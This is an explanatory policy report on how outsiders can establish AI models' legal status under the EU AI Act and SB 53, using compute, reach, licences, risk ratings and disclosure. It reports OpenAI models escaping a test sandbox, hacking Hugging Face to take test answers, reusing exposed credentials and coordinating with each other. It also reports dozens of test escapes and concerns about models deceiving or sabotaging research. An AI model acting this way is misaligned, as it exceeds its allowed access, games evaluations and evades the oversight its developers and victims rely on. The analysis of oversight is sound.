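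The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how to measure reach. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define it as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote doesn't. Their main concern is bias. A model that slants its answers slightly on political topics may have little effect on any one person but a noticeable effect on a society that uses it every day. They expect this kind of harm to be less severe than harm from dangerous capabilities, but think it is almost certainly happening already. Because it doesn't require an advanced model, reach could matter for models far below the compute threshold.

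The study recommends counting the registered users who send more than a set number of requests to a particular model in a period such as a month. Where people can use a model without registering, the provider would count IP addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may have several. Counting API customers can understate the number of users, because one customer may run an app that a million people use. The study therefore recommends that the company behind the app also report its users.

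Outsiders can't see any of these numbers, but they can see downloads and likes on Hugging Face, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, search volume, news coverage, academic citations, and mentions on forums and social media. Röttger and colleagues reject all of these as measures of reach. They reflect some kind of popularity, but don't measure how many people in the EU used a particular model last month. Several are easy to manipulate, and download counts don't exist for closed models. A single download may also serve one hobbyist or a company with millions of customers.

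Surveys fail because the Act classifies models, and people who know that they use ChatGPT often don't know which model produced the answer. The authority would also have to repeat a large survey across the member states every month or so, because users move between models. The study concludes that providers have to report user numbers, but leaves open whether the Act lets the Commission demand this.

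Outsiders may be able to apply the 10,000-user figure somewhat better than the study suggests. The figure is low, and the annex refers to users to whom a model "has been made available", which could include customers who have access but never use it. Suppose a company announces that it has a million business customers and offers its newest model to all of them. If just 1% are established in the EU, the presumption applies. But companies of that size usually have models that already exceed the compute threshold. The number of users could change the outcome for smaller, cheaper models, whose developers rarely publish customer numbers that an analyst could use this way.

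Even the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know how many users it has, because any hosting company can offer the model and each knows only its own users. Röttger and colleagues propose that every large host report its user numbers to the authority, which would add them up for each model.

### Open-source licences and pricing pages

The open-source exemption is the easiest of these tests for outsiders to apply, because most of the evidence is public by design. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, describes full or partial exemptions for open-source models and for models built for research. A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its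 training data.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences whose terms change above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so the model doesn't qualify, although people often call it open source.

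An analyst has to check which licence applies and since when. In March 2025, EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* prohibited commercial use of the open ESM3 model and hosting it behind an API. By July 2026, EvolutionaryScale described the weights and code on GitHub as available under the MIT licence, which allows both. The company may have changed its terms, or the GitHub copy may have had a different licence from the copy the model card covered. If ESM3 were a general-purpose model, it would fail the licence test under the model card's terms and pass under the MIT licence.

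The provider also must not monetize the model. An analyst can check a pricing page to see whether the provider charges for access, but the rule also covers less direct methods. A model that is free for academics but not for businesses doesn't qualify, and neither does one that people can't really use without buying technical support. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access can also count as monetization, unless the provider uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

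A price on a developer's website doesn't prove monetization, however. The guidelines allow optional paid services as long as the model remains fully usable for free. A company can give away a model's weights and also charge for access through its API, because customers who don't want to pay can run the model themselves. Analysts therefore have to read the pricing page together with the licence and the download page.

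Some of the relevant facts are private. A company may have negotiated paid licences with large customers, or may use personal data in ways its privacy policy describes only vaguely. The law is also unclear about when a free model stops being fully usable and becomes closer to an advertisement because its developer adds the best features only to the paid service. For most models, though, an hour with the public documents should be enough to settle these questions.

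The exemption from documentation duties doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, so an analyst who has settled the licence question may still need a compute estimate. The licence makes no difference to these duties for Llama 3.1 405B, because the model is far above 10^25 FLOP.

### Companies that modify a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually remains only the provider of the product it builds. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, it becomes a model provider only if it changes the model substantially, which normally means passing the one-third compute test. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it has to document its own changes and training data but not the original developer's.

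If both companies trained all of the model's parameters, an outsider can apply this test by comparing token counts instead of calculating compute. The number of parameters is the same for both companies, so a third of the compute is a third of the tokens. A company that continues training Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider after training on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of Meta's total, which is itself a major training run.

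Most modifications are so far below the line that rough estimates are good enough. Suppose an analyst knows the modification's compute to within a factor of 3 and the original model's compute to within a factor of 10. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the estimated ratio is accurate to within a factor of about 13, nine times out of ten. The analyst can then be 95% sure that a modification is below the line if it appears to have used less than about 2.6% of the original's compute. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few million examples would usually use much less than that.

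The hard cases come from the fallback threshold, which applies to modifiers who can't estimate the original model's compute. Outside the systemic-risk tier, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the modification took 10^23 FLOP. A company that knows the first figure isn't a provider, because it used only 11% of the original's compute, but a company that made the same modification and couldn't find out that figure is a provider, because it is over the fallback threshold.

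An outsider could therefore know both compute figures exactly and still get the legal status wrong, because the status also depends on what the modifier knew. Correspondence between the companies might show what the modifier knew, but a model card almost certainly wouldn't.

The Joint Research Centre's experts also worked on a different approach, a framework for deciding whether a modified model is new by how much its behavior has changed. It appeared in the same collection as Röttger and colleagues' study. Outsiders could run that kind of test if they had access to both versions. They would still need a rule for how large a change makes a model new, whereas the Commission's compute test provides a numerical threshold.

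### Placing on the market

*Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a guide by the law firm Weil, explains that placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for use or distribution in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free.

Outsiders can easily check whether a public product is on the EU market. Someone in Paris can try to open an account, look for the app or download the weights. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) lists uploading a model to a public catalogue as one way to place it on the market, and these uploads are normally dated. But it also lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which a company could do for a single European bank without anyone outside the two companies noticing.

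Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which company is the provider. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission generally treats the original developer as the provider of the model. If the developer clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the product is the provider instead. Outsiders can find an exclusion in public terms of service but not in a private contract.

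### Models that companies use only internally

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that "an internal-only research model" had played the largest confirmed part. In September, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) used the case to argue that the AI Act may cover models that their developers never release.

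The Act's wording initially appears to favor the companies. Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for one's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, notes that a developer could cite this difference to argue that using a model internally doesn't trigger the Act.

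Recital 97 offers a way around this by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model that staff use through an internal coding tool is arguably part of such a system. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but only if they aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. By implication, the Act covers internal uses that fail either condition.

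The law's reach here depends on what "essential" means. If a company uses an unreleased model to write the code behind its commercial chatbot, the model could be essential to the product. The company could reply that only the systems that run the chatbot are essential, and that engineers could have written the code another way. The condition about people's rights could also matter after a break-in, for example if a model gained access to personal data. It is less clear whether an accident can make the law apply to a use it did not previously cover.

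In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would cover internal use and tests them against the main objections. One objection comes from Article 2(6), which excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exception especially complex. For example, a model that helps design its commercial successors is used for research that also has an obvious commercial purpose.

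Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so a developer could also argue that a model it never sells is always at that stage. Apollo Research reads the exclusion as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so that it ends once staff start to rely on the model for real work. Apollo Research still considers it an open question whether the Act covers internally used models, and that seems the fairest description until the Commission or a court decides.

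In October, Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

The facts are at least as hard to establish as the law. Outsiders can't buy access to a company's internal model, time its answers or test what it knows, so the methods for estimating a closed model's size don't work on it. To apply Recital 97, an analyst would need to know that the model exists, what staff use it for, whether any of that use is in the EU, and how much the company's products depend on it. The public learned about the role of OpenAI's research model because something went wrong and OpenAI published a report. A similar model that caused no trouble would probably have stayed unknown.

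California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about internal models because it mentions internal use explicitly. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Outsiders therefore know that the rule covers internal models, but they can't tell which ones because the summaries aren't sent to the public. In the EU, even if a company published everything about an internal model, lawyers would still disagree about whether the Act applies to it.

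## What happens when outsiders use a developer's own risk rating against it?

Under SB 53, some of a company's legal duties depend on what it has written about itself. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It must then follow the framework and not make misleading statements about its compliance. These frameworks typically sort models into levels of danger and list safeguards for each level. A company that rates its own model as dangerous may therefore be legally required to apply the safeguards for that level. Outsiders can look for a breach by comparing the company's published documents, without estimating compute.

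In February 2026, The Midas Project used OpenAI's risk rating against it, alleging that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It did not dispute that the law applied to it, so nobody had to show that it had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

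### How OpenAI rated the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI counts a model as High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

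The rating came from three sets of tests: professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

Outsiders probably could not have worked out this rating for themselves. Irregular, a security company, also tested the model before release, and its results look quite different from OpenAI's:

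| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network scenarios solved | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Below High | Below High | High |

On Irregular's tests, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. Those results alone would have given an outsider no grounds for rating the newer model higher, but The Midas Project could rely on the rating OpenAI had published. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that brings it extra duties, except perhaps to advertise how capable its model is, so a High rating is fairly good evidence of that danger and deserves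 more trust than a low one.

### Two readings of one rule

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) lists what a High rating is supposed to trigger. OpenAI must tighten security, guard against misuse by customers, help defenders, and protect against misalignment when it uses the model heavily for its own research. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The February dispute was about when the protections against misalignment apply.

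| | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A High cybersecurity rating | A High cybersecurity rating together with long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have that autonomy? | OpenAI cannot show that it didn't | No, judging by indirect tests and internal experts |
| Was the rule unclear? | If so, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release | Yes, and the system card explains it |
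| Conclusion | OpenAI broke its own framework | The safeguards were not required |

In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High rating alone was enough to require the safeguards. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to operate independently over extended periods.

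This makes some sense. OpenAI worries that a model used internally might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its research, and hacking skill may not be enough for that if the model cannot carry out a long plan by itself.

The wording is less favorable to OpenAI, which concedes that readers could understand it as The Midas Project did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project's own account of the dispute, that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also concluded the wording was unambiguous.

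SB 53 allows a company to change its framework, so the allegation would have been much weaker if OpenAI had rewritten the rule before releasing the model. But OpenAI explained what it had meant by the rule only in the document released with the model. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

### What the public documents could settle

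The documents establish the rating and largely establish which safeguards OpenAI had in place. Most of the safeguards in the system card are against misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, suspending accounts and checking some users' identities. To guard against misalignment, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring could not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the internal document in which it justifies its safeguards.

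If the framework did require safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI came close to admitting that it lacked them. It may have had other safeguards that it did not describe, because the card's section on cybersecurity safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers.

Nobody outside the company can check the finding on autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither a robust test for long-range autonomy nor a set threshold. It relied on its experts' judgment and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Some evidence in the same card counts against the finding. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that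 OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Because OpenAI had not set a threshold, this evidence does not prove that the model had passed one.

OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability. But when it could not properly measure the model's autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards against misalignment. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber capability, even its own reading of the rule would have required those safeguards.

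It is also unclear which of its safety frameworks SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California, but in July she called that framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers loss of control over a model. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's main safety policy. If OpenAI did the same, departing from the Preparedness Framework would not by itself violate the duty to follow the framework written for SB 53. Misleading statements about compliance could still be a violation.

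### What the Attorney General did

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. Its later investigation of OpenAI is about the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

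Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them securely, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company's promises can matter under a general law against deceptive business practices even if they are not in a framework that SB 53 requires.

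OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident.

The suit suggests how much a comparison of public documents can miss. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to more than 80 when the state investigated. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, so even an investigator with legal powers may not have the full record.

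### The second allegation

Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models involved may have reached Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

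Johnston thought the models reached this level on a plain reading, because they had spent a weekend trying different ways into Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he acknowledged the definition was vague. It refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition.

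The break-in also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so even OpenAI's reading now seemed to require the safeguards against misalignment. The break-in does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy five months earlier, since the July models were newer and more capable.

It does make OpenAI's reliance on indirect tests look riskier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role in the break-in, reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI later admitted that it had never been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face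 breach*.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules cover only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and they exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A state official confirmed at an August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. OpenAI's own framework was therefore the more promising basis for a complaint under SB 53.

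In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 28 August, it restarted the large run it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI itself decided the rating, what safeguards would be enough and when they were in place.

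OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In February it had promised to make the rule on autonomy more explicit in future versions. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a version with a more explicit rule.

### Should companies write the rules?

When a law incorporates a company's own risk categories, the developer supplies both the rule and the facts, whereas legislators set the rule for a compute threshold and the developer holds only the facts. OpenAI defined its High category, designed most of the tests, judged the results and then explained what its definition had meant.

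This design makes sense because developers know their systems best, and their tests change faster than legislators can amend a statute. OpenAI, for example, introduced its network scenarios in April 2025, replaced its set of hacking puzzles that July, and added more scenarios in August, in November and for GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing technical standards, because nobody yet knows which ones are best.

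The design was also politically achievable. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener told KQED that he worked to produce a meaningful law that Newsom would sign. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws around safety frameworks.

Outside checks can work well when a company writes a precise rule. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI agreed on the score but answered that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

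Companies have reason to avoid precise rules and high ratings, which weakens this method. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Legal penalties probably add to the pressure and may also discourage candor. The Midas Project's strongest evidence on missing safeguards was OpenAI's own admission about its monitoring, so OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if it had published less.

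A company can also control when its rule applies by deciding what counts as a new model. Google's framework requires fresh risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along, but Google's customers can't check this.

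Independent auditors could check facts like these, but they would not help much if the framework required little. Gallagher therefore favors separating those who write the standards from those who must follow them, as in American accounting. There, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the technical methods. This would keep the rules flexible without letting a developer decide after a release what its rule had meant.

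## Which missing facts do developers control, and what can be inferred from silence?

Developers choose what outsiders learn about most of the facts that decide a model's legal status. The Midas Project, for example, could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had published a risk rating and an admission about its monitoring. A few facts are also known to others, such as a hosting company, an outside tester or the victim of an incident. The table shows who holds each fact and how many of 13 leading developers had published it for their main model, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

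| Fact | Who holds it | Developers that published it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The developer, and anyone who can download the weights | At most 7 |
| Amount of training data | The developer | 5 |
| Training compute | The developer, and any regulator it has told | 2 |
| Base model behind a product | The developer | 7 |
| Number of users | The developer, and for open models each hosting company | None in detail |
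| Results of risk tests, at release | The developer, and any outside testers it hired | 4 |
| Evidence that safeguards work | The developer | 3 |
| Incidents | The developer, if it notices, and whoever suffered the harm | No count |

The amount of training data is probably the hardest of these facts to estimate, because a model's price, speed and answers do not reveal it. User numbers are unusual because the developer may not have them either. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, told the researchers that they lack information from their customers about how heavily people use the models.

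### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index scores developers on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover how people use it. A developer gets a point for each disclosure that is specific enough.

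For the latest edition, published in December 2025, the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 exaggerates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell to 30%, from 74% the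 year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results.

The average score on compute was 26%, but IBM and Writer both scored 100%, and the other eleven developers averaged 12%. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned one point out of nine for stating that they train in their own data centers, which does not help analysts calculate compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

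Developers averaged 15% on the properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, and eight disclosed none of them. The five that gave the amount of data were Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. All of these except Writer release their weights, so outsiders can also count the parameters and apply the counting formula. Outsiders can get a reasonable compute figure for five of the 13 developers, though only two publish one. The other eight include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

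No developer disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Training on test answers raises a model's scores, so without this information analysts may overestimate compute when they infer it from those scores.

Analysts sometimes miss facts that a company has disclosed. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also ran an AI agent. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on 8. Analysts should therefore check that a company really hasn't disclosed a fact before drawing conclusions from its silence. For data and compute, though, the agent added at most one item per company, so the gaps there are probably real.

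Developers may also tell selected parties more than they tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organizations, notes that developers increasingly share information privately and that both voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this.

### Missing and late model cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. The phrase had no fixed meaning. SB 53, which defines the term in California, was not yet law, and OpenAI may have meant only that it had better models. The remark also doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 exceeds Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's speculative listing of the model as above that level.

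The missing card for GPT-4.1 did not mean that nobody had tested the model. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported some of its safety results. The model scored 0.23, worse than GPT-4o-mini and o3, on StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. The scores don't show whether OpenAI ran the test before the original release.

Google gave a different reason for the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it launched in late March 2025 as its most capable model so far. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model still had no card on 9 April. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", an answer it had first given a week earlier. OpenAI had also published the card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product.

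Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it and other companies made a similar pledge, with an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides when the exception applies.

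xAI gave no reason at all. It had also signed the Seoul pledge, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and did not answer questions about whether one existed, Fortune (2025) reported.

In other cases, a card may be missing because there is no new model. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 forum post, pointed out that OpenAI had published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for GPT-5.4 Pro. A later edit added that Pro products had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, and that they are probably the Thinking models with extra software that uses more computation on each answer. Only OpenAI knows which model answers when a customer selects Pro, but if it is the Thinking model, the European Commission would presumably count the two products as one model. According to the post, the combination is still meaningfully more capable in areas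 that matter for catastrophic risk, so tests of the Thinking model alone could understate the danger.

Developers can also publish a system card and leave things out. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes two choices that seem specific to Anthropic's card. Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. It also added a background safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who tested the model on those tasks without knowing about the safeguard could underestimate its abilities.

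### What became public about the Hugging Face break-in

Incidents are harder for a developer to keep secret, because the victim has its own evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced. OpenAI (2026) describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test environment, reached the internet and took the test's answers from Hugging Face's production database.

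Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, and OpenAI followed on 21 July (Willison, 2026). Until then, Hugging Face could say only that an autonomous AI agent running on an unknown model had attacked it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and notified law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests.

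More details emerged gradually. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

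State officials started with mostly public information. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they describe the incident "based on public reporting" and link to news articles and the two companies' own posts. They ask OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including anything on earlier incidents and on how OpenAI discovered this one.

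OpenAI and the attorneys general gave different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the activity. OpenAI wrote that its security team had found it internally. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had been unaware of the escape during the attack and had identified its own models only after Hugging Face went to the FBI. OpenAI's post gives no date for the discovery, so both accounts could be true if its team found the activity late. Outsiders could not tell from the public documents whether that was the case.

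*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that even the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office's power to demand documents from providers took effect on 2 August, about two weeks after the disclosures.

This case shows that a developer can be silent because it doesn't know the facts. Until OpenAI made the connection, its silence wasn't evidence that it was hiding something. If the models had broken into a company that failed to notice, the public might never have heard about the break-in.

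### Why developers keep quiet

Developers have reasonable grounds for some of their secrecy. Competition probably matters most for compute. Rivals can test a released model themselves, and if they also knew how much compute it used, they could tell how efficiently its developer trains and roughly what it would cost to catch up. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged this kind of downside to disclosure in his December statement about the company's compute.

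Legal risk better explains why developers stay silent about data and tests. Wan and colleagues think copyright suits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. Reporting a model's risks could also make it easier to sue the developer if the model later harms someone in those ways.

Secrecy can also protect the public. A detailed description of a safeguard may help attackers get around it, and early news of a flaw may help them exploit it. OpenAI did not name the faulty software in its first post about the break-in, but did so a week later, after telling the vendor. Such delays are normal in computer security. But security doesn't justify every omission. Eight of the 13 developers describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

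Developers sometimes stay silent for more mundane reasons. A contract may forbid a developer to publish figures that belong to its cloud provider. One company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy, and another that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

These pressures leave companies a lot of freedom over what to disclose. IBM earned every available point on data, compute and other resources, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that such differences mostly reflect how much each company values transparency.

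The competitive argument is also weaker for withholding a model's legal status than for withholding its exact compute. If a company said only that a leading model was above 10^25 FLOP, rivals would learn almost nothing, because they already assume it. Ritchie argues that companies already know their compute because they need it for regulatory reporting, and could publish the figures by the end of the day. Bachler and his co-authors quote Altman as saying in September that OpenAI wants "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent".

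### The unravelling argument

An analyst might read a developer's silence as a sign of bad news. The unravelling argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, supports this inference when disclosure is free and anyone can check it. A seller with good news then has every reason to reveal it, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has bad news.

Suppose five developers' models used 2, 6, 12, 30 and 50 × 10^24 FLOP. The last three exceed the European threshold of 10 × 10^24. Outsiders know the five figures but not which developer each belongs to. Every developer wants to appear to have used as little compute as possible, because more compute attracts more scrutiny.

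If nobody publishes, outsiders assume each developer is at the average, 20 × 10^24. The first three are below that, so they publish. The third does so even though it is slightly above the threshold, because outsiders would otherwise assume it was at twice the threshold. Outsiders then assume the two silent developers are at their own average, 40 × 10^24. That is too high for the developer at 30 × 10^24, so it publishes too. Only the developer at 50 × 10^24 stays silent, and outsiders can still work out its figure.

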